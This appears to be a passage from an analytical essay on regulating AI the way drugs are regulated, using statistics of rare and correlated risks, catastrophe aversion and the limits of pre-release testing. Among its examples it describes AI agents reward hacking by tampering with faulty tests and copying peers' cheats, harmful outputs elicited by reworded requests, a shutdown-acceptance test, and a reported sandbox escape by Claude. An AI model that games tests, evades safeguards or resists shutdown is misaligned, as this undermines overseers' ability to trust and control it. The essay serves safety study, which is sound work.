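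A regulator could also weigh benefits in the usual way. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites surveys in which 24% to 49% of users turned to such chatbots for mental health. If many of them benefit, a ban could do more harm than good, and restricting use by people at greatest risk might work better, as it did with natalizumab. Those restrictions would have to work, though. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but the parents' side received no alerts.

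A chatbot company that runs its own model can replace it for everyone within days, whereas a drug company cannot take back pills that people have already swallowed. But a bad update also reaches everyone at once. Users' outcomes are roughly independent only while the version stays the same, so a regulator would have to treat each major update a bit like a new drug. Even after a bad update, the harm usually falls on one user at a time, and there is time to find and fix it.

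### Misuse: the user is looking for the worst case

Someone who wants an AI model's help with a biological weapon deliberately looks for a way to make the safeguards fail. They reword the request, disguise it or split it into innocent-looking questions, and keep trying until something works. Drug side effects are different because nobody searches the population for the person who will react worst to penicillin and then arranges for that person to take it.

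This makes the record of ordinary use a very poor guide. Suppose a model refuses to help with such weapons 999 times out of 1,000, and one conversation in ten million seeks that help.

- A billion ordinary conversations contain 100 attempts, and 100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1 expected successes.
- One determined attacker who makes 5,000 attempts has a 1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3% chance of at least one success.

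The billion conversations would probably contain no successful attack, and the rule of three would then put the risk below three in a billion per conversation. That figure would be fair for the average conversation, but the regulator would learn almost nothing from it about the attacker. The example also understates the risk, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from each refusal.

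In practice, a company might notice the attempts and close the account, and an attacker who gets an answer still has much to do before carrying out an attack. But attackers can share what they learn. Once one publishes a method that works, the next attacker's chance of success is no longer independent of the first one's.

Attackers may not need the company's permission to use the model either. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that a drug that never reaches the market sits on a shelf, and there is little danger that anyone will seize it for another purpose. Someone who steals an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the company's safeguards. People can also modify a model after a regulator has examined it. Once attackers have their own copy, the company can't withdraw it as OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update.

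Companies already treat suspected attackers differently from distressed users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes how staff investigate individual cases that suggest serious violence, and notify the police when they see an imminent and credible threat. This is more like detective work than pharmacovigilance, because the aim is to find one dangerous person before an attack. A precise estimate of how many such people exist would not help much.

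Counting cases, as regulators do with drug side effects, works for some kinds of AI misuse. For example, criminals use AI to imitate people's voices and defraud their relatives. This fraud has many separate victims, limited damage in each case and many chances to learn. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that analysts could estimate how many people it reaches by combining surveys with census data. Counting stops working for misuse in which a single success could kill thousands of people.

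### Loss of control: a million copies, one flaw

A company can run millions of copies of the same AI model, so a year without a serious failure would seem to provide millions of clean trials, ideal for applying the rule of three.

But the copies are identical, so they may all react to the same situation in the same way. Suppose a model has a flaw that would make every copy fail after a certain change to software they all use, and that change has a 10% chance of happening in any year. If a million copies run for a year, there is a 90% chance that none of them fails. A regulator who saw no failures and counted each copy as a separate trial would conclude that the risk per copy was below 3 in a million per year, when it was 1 in 10.

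The regulator has observed only one trial, because the situation either arose or it didn't. Even after ten years without a failure, the 95% upper bound would be 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26% per year, and running ten million copies instead of one million would not lower it.

This is the extreme case. Real copies work on different tasks with different instructions, so their failures will be only partly correlated. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers some of the best evidence so far on how strong the correlation is. Vaid, of Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six commercial models. Of these agents, 16,129 were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results provide a good deal of evidence about how copies behave together.

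Each agent had to solve a programming problem and run tests on its answer. One of the tests was wrong, so any correct solution would fail it. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In most of the experiments, agents could see a record of their teammates' work.

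| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| Work by six neighbours in a network of 256 agents, none of them cheating | 2% |
| The same, with at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |

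Agents are much more likely to fail together if they see another agent's cheat accepted. If four agents each cheated independently 7% of the time, all four would cheat in about 1 in 42,000 teams (0.07^4). If one agent cheats 7% of the time and the other three each cheat 94% of the time after seeing its cheat accepted, all four cheat in roughly 1 in 17 teams (0.07 × 0.94^3). Testing the agents one at a time would then underestimate the risk of a joint failure more than two-thousandfold, though this is only a rough illustration because it combines figures from different experiments.

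Vaid also found the other kind of correlation, in which agents respond alike to a common cause without seeing each other's work. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions said that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 cheated in a comparison group that did not get this sentence and saw an empty team record. One sentence in the instructions can therefore change the behaviour of every copy that reads it.

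The spread of bad behaviour can be limited. In the 256-agent networks, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but when honest agents posted warnings it reached only 12%. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So a flaw in one company's model need not exist in another's, although Vaid cites a different study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

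Cheating on a programming test is also very different from loss of control. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task involved programming, and none of the agents was trying to escape its operators. The study shows that the assumption of independence can fail badly among AI agents, but it does not measure how likely a catastrophe is. The Hugging Face break-in shows that agents sometimes do worse things than cheat, but one incident is not enough to estimate a rate.

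The last feature of drug safety is time to correct the mistake. If an agent deletes some files before somebody switches it off, a company can count the failure and learn from it. The failures that matter most are the ones where nobody can switch the agent off, so by definition they leave no time for correction.

### Carpenter and Ezell on drug-style approval

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the drug comparison in 2024. They point out that drug approval depends on conditions that regulators take for granted, including that everybody knows what the product is. A molecule stays the same from one patient to the next, so regulators can pool the experience of thousands of patients. But developers and users keep modifying AI models in ways that change the risk.

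The more important condition concerns the harms. Carpenter and Ezell argue that in medicine, adverse events are mostly known and detectable, and statisticians have well-established ways to estimate how likely they are. For example, many drugs strain the liver, so reviewers know to look for liver damage, and they know how to measure it and what it leads to. Adverse events are also common enough in trials for large-sample statistics to work. This account is slightly too favorable to drug regulation, because rare side effects often come to light only after approval, but reviewers do know roughly what kinds of harm to look for.

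Carpenter and Ezell doubt that regulators can do the same for the most capable AI models. They point to Knightian uncertainty, where we can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them, and to a deeper difficulty, which is that we may not even be able to list all the events. Testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses mostly look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Financial regulators had this problem before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

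They also describe the risks from AI as "highly diffusive and contagious". They partly mean that a dangerous model built in a country with weak rules could do damage in countries with strict ones, so AI regulation needs more international agreement than drug regulation does. Vaid's experiments, published two years later, show that contagion can also occur among AI agents.

Insurers and intelligence agencies regularly ask experts for rough probabilities, which may be better than none, but there has to be some limit on how rough they can be. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that analysts should decline to give an estimate if its plausible range covers more than two orders of magnitude, meaning the top is over 100 times the bottom. If experts are guessing at the odds of losing control of AI, as Hinton says, many of their estimates would fail this test. A benefit-risk assessment would then depend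 almost entirely on which expert the regulator asked.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that when the probabilities are unknown, the fact that somebody can imagine AI ending the world does not justify the most restrictive regulation. They think regulators should also consider how people would probably react as the danger developed. This seems right, since one can imagine a terrible outcome for almost any powerful technology, and a rule that ignored probability would forbid most of them. But they offer no formula for how much weight a regulator should give an unlikely catastrophe.

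They prefer to learn by experiment. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they think lighter rules for AI, such as requirements to report incidents and register models, could teach regulators enough to make an approval system workable later. They admit that if one of the most severe risks materialises while regulators are still learning, it may be hard to recover from, so the most catastrophic risks may need stricter rules from the start.

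## Is one disaster worse than the same number of separate deaths?

Imagine a drug that 10 million people take each year and that kills 1 in 10,000 of them, each death independent of the others. Imagine also a technology that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a million people. As with the medicine and the plant in the imaginary city, the averages are equal, here at 1,000 deaths a year:

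- drug: 10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 deaths
- technology: 1/1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths

The standard deviation of yearly deaths, which measures how far results tend to stray from the average, is about 32 for the drug and about 31,600 for the technology. The drug will almost certainly kill between 900 and 1,100 people in any year. The technology kills no one in 999 years out of 1,000 and a million people in the other year.

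Someone who would rather live with the drug is averse to catastrophes. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as a preference, between two risks with the same expected number of deaths, for the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out. In the paper's terms, the opposite preference is catastrophe acceptance, and having no preference is catastrophe neutrality.

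### The case for counting every death equally

The simplest argument for neutrality is that each of the million people killed in the accident loses exactly what a victim of the drug loses. Dying alongside many others does not make a person's death a greater loss to that person.

In standard cost-benefit analysis, economists multiply the expected number of deaths by the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Rheinberger and Treich report that the US Environmental Protection Agency used a figure of about $8 million at the time. At that value, eliminating either the drug's deaths or the technology's would be worth 1,000 × $8 million = $8 billion a year.

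Giving disasters extra weight can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a government can afford only one of two safety programmes. The first would prevent 100 deaths from the drug each year. The second would make the technology's accident 5% less likely, which would prevent 50 deaths a year on average. If officials count each death in a disaster as three deaths, the second programme scores 150 to the first's 100, so they choose the second. On average, 50 more people then die each year than if officials had counted every death once.

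Aversion to disasters can conflict with fairness too. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that anyone who prefers to share risks equally must, to be consistent, accept a wider spread in the number of deaths. Two people are enough to show why. Suppose that between them they must bear a 20% risk of death, and that their fates are independent:

| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
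| One person bears the whole 20% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Each bears 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way. Sharing the risk is fairer, but it creates a 1% chance of losing both people.

Keeney's proof assumes independent risks, so it does not apply to a technology that kills all its victims in one accident. In any case, the drug and the technology are equally fair if each spreads its risk evenly over the people exposed. Fairness matters more when a government tries to make a disaster smaller, for example by moving a dangerous plant from a city to a village. The move reduces the largest possible death toll, but the villagers then bear a risk for the city's benefit.

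### Why the death toll alone is a poor measure

Some analysts have tried to build catastrophe aversion into the count itself. They treat an accident that kills N people as if it had killed N^α people, where α is a number they choose. If α is above 1, one large accident counts for more than many small ones with the same total. Applied to the drug and the technology, with each drug death as a separate accident, the method gives these yearly averages:

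| α | Drug | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 251 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 1,000 | 3,981 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Raising α from 0.9 to 1.1 moves the technology from a quarter as bad as the drug to four times as bad, and it's hard to see what evidence an official could use to choose the value.

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, draw on several empirical studies to argue that no formula based only on the number of deaths is justified, partly because people also treat an accident as a signal of future trouble. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no known deaths, but it led to much stricter and more expensive regulation of American reactors. The public learns almost nothing new about buses from a crash that kills 30 people. If an AI agent killed three people while its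 operators tried and failed to switch it off, that would be much worse news, because other copies might do the same.

Two travel examples from Rheinberger and Treich show that whether it is worse for people to die together depends heavily on what else is lost. The American president and vice president avoid flying together because the country would be in trouble if it lost both at once. But the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, though they don't know which. If they fly separately, one dies and three grieve. If they fly together, there is a three-quarters chance that all survive and a one-quarter chance that all die. The expected number of deaths is one either way, and Schelling thought the family should fly together. Both choices seem sensible, even though they are opposite.

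### What people choose when researchers ask them

Perhaps a democratic government should give disasters extra weight simply because its citizens want it to, but the evidence that they want this is weak. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen showed catastrophe acceptance, three showed aversion and three were mixed.

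Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about deaths on the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

People's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered a choice between a programme with a certain result and a gamble that might save everybody or nobody, with the same expected result. When the results were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result, but only 22% did when they were described as deaths. Druckman later mentioned both deaths and lives saved, and 43% chose the certain result.

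Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, found an aversion to risking multiple deaths. They asked 118 people whether a group of 100 should sacrifice one unidentified member for certain or have each member face an independent 1% risk of death. The independent risks carry about a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Of the 118 people, 100 approved of the sacrifice. But when Keller and Sarin asked a similar question, 42 of their 53 subjects preferred that everyone share the risk.

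The other two studies that found aversion involved unusual respondents or an unusual danger. One questioned 22 senior French officials, some of whom may have been thinking of their own responsibility for local safety. The other asked about nuclear accidents, which people tend to dread. Rheinberger's own study of road accidents found mild acceptance, equivalent to an α of 0.84.

All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people at risk, so they are weak evidence about how people would judge a disaster that kills a million. People also become numb to large numbers, and may feel hardly worse about 100,000 deaths than about 10,000. This numbness could explain some of the acceptance, but it is not a good reason to care less about the extra 90,000 people. The surveys mostly undermine the claim that the public demands extra weight for disasters, but they don't show that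 the public would be right to refuse it.

### Social collapse and lost generations

A better argument for treating the technology as worse is that a large disaster causes harm beyond the initial deaths. If an accident destroys a country's hospitals, food supply or government, more people die later. Rheinberger and Treich point out that courts and insurers may also stop working, so the threat of paying compensation does less to make companies careful.

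The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares the sure loss of 200 lives with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million, roughly two-thirds of the American population when he wrote. The expected loss is 200 lives in both cases. Sunstein would deal with the larger danger first, because he thinks losing 200 million people would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

This is plausible, but it doesn't require valuing a person's life more because they died in a disaster. If a million deaths would lead to another 500,000 through hunger and untreated illness, the technology's expected toll is 1,500 a year rather than 1,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis should include those additional deaths. It is also unclear how many deaths would cause a collapse. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans over a few years without causing the country's institutions to collapse. A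 million deaths in one city in one day might do more damage, and a million deaths in Estonia, which has fewer than 1.4 million people, would nearly destroy the nation.

If a disaster killed everybody, all later generations would be lost too. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people would think the larger difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because survivors could rebuild and humanity might have a very long future.

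If humanity would otherwise last another thousand years, with 100 million births a year, extinction would prevent 100 billion lives and kill the roughly eight billion people alive now. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, in an estimate described by Rheinberger and Treich, valued preventing extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion by multiplying 12 billion people by $28 million each. He chose a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction, but his calculation counts only people alive at the time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the figure is far too small.

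Some people deny that preventing a life harms anyone, because the person who would have lived it never exists to lose anything. They can still think extinction would be terrible, but they do not count the lost lives of billions of future people as part of the harm. The argument about future people also does not apply to the imaginary technology, because a million deaths would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive to have descendants.

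### Losing the chance to learn

The drug and the technology cause the same expected number of deaths in one year, but probably not over ten. Doctors treating 10 million patients would have about a thousand deaths a year to investigate. Suppose that after two years they learn which patients are in danger, as they did with natalizumab, and can prevent 80% of the deaths. The ten-year totals are then:

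- drug: (2 × 1,000) + (8 × 200) = 3,600 deaths
- technology, if nobody learns how to make it safer: 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 expected deaths

There is a 99% chance that nothing goes wrong with the technology in those ten years. As with the plant beside the imaginary city, people would learn little about the danger from a clean record, and they might relax their precautions.

If the accident happened, a million people would die, but the country could at least study it afterwards, whereas extinction would leave nobody to learn from it.

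Sunstein (2006) suggests in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that when a harm may be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should accept some loss now, such as a delay, to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. He calls this ability an "option". Whether it is worth keeping depends on how much is lost. Pausing RotaShield vaccinations kept such an option with little loss. Delaying a useful technology for years, with no prospect of better data, would be much harder to justify.

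### Ruin: small gambles that end in certain loss

A gambler who loses everything cannot keep playing to win it back. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call this kind of unrecoverable loss "ruin" and argue that societies should not risk it. The reasoning that makes one small risk of ruin look acceptable also applies to the next, and a society that keeps accepting such risks will eventually be ruined.

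The arithmetic is the same as for patients in a drug trial, with years in place of patients. If the risk in each year is p, the chance of at least one disaster in t years is 1 − (1 − p)^t:

| Risk per year | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 99.3% |

A regulator who approves products one at a time could move from the upper row to the lower one without noticing. If ten companies each run an independent 0.1% risk per year, the combined risk is about 1% per year, or nearly 40% over 50 years.

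Repeated disasters don't make the technology worse than the drug if people can recover from each one. Over 50 years, the technology and the drug would each kill 50,000 people on average. Ruin is different because people can't recover from it. Taleb and colleagues would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harms and reserve their strict rule for harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be reversed. For example, they consider the possible harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited.

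Ruin becomes certain only if the risk does not shrink fast enough. If a 1% risk halves every year, the total chance of disaster never reaches 2%. The argument is therefore strong against a permanent danger but much weaker against one that people can soon reduce.

Anyone who argues from the risk of ruin also has to show that ruin is a real possibility. Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which they think could cause global harm. The Parrott Lab, a plant-science group at the University of Georgia, objects that Taleb and colleagues ignore how crops and genes behave. That dispute is about biology, so probability theory can't settle it. People who argue that AI could cause ruin likewise need a plausible account of how a system could do irreversible damage everywhere.

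### Precaution carries risks too

Many laws and treaties contain some version of the precautionary principle. The mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, holds that governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage just because they lack full scientific certainty. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, as Hinton wants to do with AI developers.

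*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejects the strong version of the principle because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Going without RotaShield, for example, was dangerous in countries where rotavirus killed many children. Withholding an AI system because it might help terrorists make a virus is also risky, since the same system might help doctors stop one.

Taleb and colleagues try to avoid this objection by applying their rule only to ruin, which they treat as an infinite loss that no finite benefit can outweigh. But if refusing a technology also carries a tiny chance of ruin, perhaps from a pandemic it could have stopped, both choices have an infinite expected loss. Choosing between them then requires comparing how likely each is to lead to ruin, using the rough probabilities that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

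Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons for taking precautions against worst-case scenarios. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And sometimes nobody knows the probabilities. The first two are reasons to take the expected number of deaths seriously, which someone who counts every death equally already does. Only the lack of probabilities calls for a different method.

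One such method is maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose an accident with a technology could kill up to a million people, while banning the technology could lead to up to 20,000 deaths. Under maximin, the ban is the better policy whether the chance of the accident is one in ten or one in ten billion. In *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), Sunstein mentions AI as a possible example of Knightian uncertainty. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, goes further and calls AI a prime case for maximin.

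The Lawfare article, however, recommends maximin only where the risk of catastrophe is more than trivial. This restriction is sensible because otherwise anyone could block a technology by inventing a catastrophe it might cause. But a regulator who decides whether a risk is trivial is already judging its probability, if only crudely.

### From a thousand deaths to the end of civilisation

A regulator who gives disasters no extra weight should still demand much lower probabilities for larger ones. Suppose that banning a technology would cost 500 lives a year, because people would lose its medical benefits. The ban saves more lives than it costs if the yearly chance of disaster is above these levels:

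| Deaths in the disaster | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 8,000,000,000 | 1 in 16 million |

Catastrophe aversion would lower the figures for large disasters further, and some regulators of industrial hazards write it into their numerical limits.

There is little reason to treat an event that kills 1,000 people as worse than 1,000 separate deaths. It would not normally bring down a country, and it would not end humanity's future or its ability to recover. The strongest remaining reason for extra caution is that a drug regulator might act after the first few deaths, whereas no one could learn from the event until all 1,000 people had died. The event might also be a warning of something worse. But if investigators could find the cause and prevent a repeat, a regulator could reasonably weigh those 1,000 deaths much as it weighs 1,000 deaths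 from a drug.

At a million deaths, the knock-on effects become important, and any lessons come only after a very large loss of life. The arguments from lost generations and from ruin apply to humanity as a whole only when a disaster would kill everybody or permanently damage civilisation. For that kind of loss, the break-even chance of 1 in 16 million is too high, because the calculation includes only the people alive today.

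## Can testing before release show that a catastrophe is unlikely enough?

Aircraft engineers faced this question decades before AI developers did. When computers began to control airliners, the most often quoted requirement for their critical systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. The limit is this strict because airliners fly so many hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the chance of at least one such failure in a single critical system at about 10% for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

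### The limits of counting failures

Software fails when an input exposes a fault that was there from the start, not because it wears out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long a tester would have to wait for a failure. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure is more than 1.1 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

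A tester can instead stop after a long enough run without failures. By the rule of three, the number of clean trials needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate that the tester wants to rule out:

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures (95% confidence) | Trials needed if one failure occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

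An AI company can easily run 30,000 test conversations. Even 3 billion trials would be more feasible for a chatbot than for an aircraft. If each conversation lasted a minute, one copy of the chatbot would need about 5,700 years, but 10,000 copies running in parallel could finish in seven months. Longer tasks are harder to test. If each took an AI agent a day, a million copies would need more than eight years to complete 3 billion.

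One in a billion may also be far too weak a limit. Widely used AI models answer billions of queries a day, or roughly a trillion a year. In the earlier example of a technology whose accident would kill a million people, a ban saved lives on balance if the yearly chance of an accident was above 1 in 2,000. Keeping the yearly chance below that level over a trillion independent queries requires a chance of catastrophe per query below 1 in 2 quadrillion. Showing this by counting queries that cause no catastrophe would take 6 quadrillion of them, or 6,000 years of normal use.

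Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. For one program from an earlier experiment, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a test with no failures. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for a certain time without failing should give even odds that it will run that long again. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, a tester must therefore first watch a billion hours without failure. A tester with far less time can be confident only if they had strong reasons for confidence before the test began. Engineers sometimes have such reasons, because they have kept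 a design simple or changed a trusted one only slightly, but neither is usually true of a new AI model.

A good track record provides only limited evidence that the next model is safe. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, that leaves a 1-in-12 chance that the eleventh is unsafe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on its own Claude models relies partly on experience with earlier models to argue that severe hidden problems are unlikely. This is reasonable evidence, but it can't support a claim that the risk is one in a million.

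Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers can simulate very long tests. They think the weak points are now the test set-up and the method of deciding whether the software failed, because an error in either can make a bad system look good.

### Forecasting from near misses

Testers who only count failures miss how likely each query was to cause one. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer tomorrow. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's reply shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison. A query that produces the behaviour once in 1,000 tries and one that produces it once in a trillion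 will probably both look safe if a tester tries each once. But a tester who finds many queries like the first should expect some failures among a larger number of queries.

The method turns this idea into a forecast using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The steps are:

- Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
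- Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
- Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score of the worst query to expect among n queries: ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

The straight line rests on the assumption that the far end of the distribution follows the Gumbel pattern, one of three that extreme value theory allows. Jones and colleagues argue that this is the pattern to expect here.

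Imagine a test with 1,000 queries. The worst query in the whole set works once in 10,000 tries, and the tenth worst, which stands for the worst in a typical hundred, works once in 100 million. The line then gives:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
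| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the number of zeros in the odds that the most effective query elicits the harmful behavior, from 1 in 10,000 with 1,000 queries to 1 in 100 with 10,000. A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but a set of 100,000 would probably include one that elicits the behavior a tenth of the time.

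Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with results from samples of 10,000 to 90,000. They mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate this from the model's word probabilities without generating thousands of replies.

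Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the settings with worst-query forecasts, 72% of the forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. For the average to be that high, the other 28% must typically have been off by a factor of more than 3,000. Most of those large misses presumably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

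The forecast was too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers generated at least 100 replies to each query and looked for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. They forecast whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts, and were right 75% of the time.

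The researchers also tested the method on loss of control, using 100,000 sets of standing instructions that gave Claude different jobs and personalities. Claude then answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. Forecasts of its highest chance of picking the bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The forecasts were accurate, but multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of what an agent would do with access to real computers.

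Jones and colleagues never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond their test set. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, and it may, but a line through ten points becomes less reliable the further one extends it. Checking the method at that scale would take about as much testing as it is meant to replace.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that trying each request once can miss most of the requests a model will answer harmfully if asked many times. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five small models whose weights are public, without trying to get around the safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully on the first try. When they tried each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest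 of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Generating more than 3 million replies for every model is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adjusting its internal activity while it runs, which makes harmful replies much more common. They collect replies from the copy and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This corrects for how rarely the original model would have produced that reply.

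Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe copy gives it once in 10:

- weight of each harmful reply: (1/10,000) ÷ (1/10) = 1/1,000
- harmful replies in 500 tries with the copy: about 50
- estimate for the original model: 50 × 1/1,000 ÷ 500 = 1 in 10,000

A tester who made 500 tries with the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply at all.

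The method works badly if the copy is too different from the original, because a few replies with huge weights then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models, or let the copy write only the first few words and the original write the rest. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies but used 10 to 20 times fewer. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

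The most worrying result came from having another AI model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each question. For one question about spreading hostility to foreigners, the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase, about two million times higher. Testers can therefore infer very little about the risk from one wording using a precise estimate for another.

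Angell and colleagues get around this by estimating the risk for many wordings and applying extreme value theory to the results, as Jones and colleagues did. Using 30% of the paraphrases, Angell's team accurately predicted how bad the worst of the other 70% would be. This was an easy test, though, because the second group was only about twice as large as the first and apparently contained other paraphrases of the same questions.

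### What these forecasts take for granted

Both methods assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, and that somebody, or some program, can recognise a harmful output.

Attackers deliberately break the assumption that queries after release will resemble those in testing. The simulated attackers in Jones and colleagues' experiments did not learn from refusals. A real attacker who notices that a certain wording almost worked will try similar wordings, and will soon be sending queries that were extremely rare in the test set. The forecast can still be right about the original population of queries, but the risk now depends on the queries the attacker chooses.

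Giving a model new tools after testing can also make the test results less reliable as a guide to its behavior, even if nobody intends harm. If a company tests a chatbot and later lets it browse the web or run programs on customers' computers, the model will meet situations that no test contained. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict how reliable a program would be in another, because they could not measure how different the two were.

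Testers can be wrong even about the test environment. 凤凰网's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anthropic's review of more than 140,000 cybersecurity tests. In three of them, Claude, running with reduced safeguards, had reached the real internet and entered the systems of real organisations. According to Anthropic, Claude had mistaken what it first found there for part of the simulation. At that rate, about 1 in 47,000, a company that ran 30,000 such tests would have had a 53% chance of seeing no cases.

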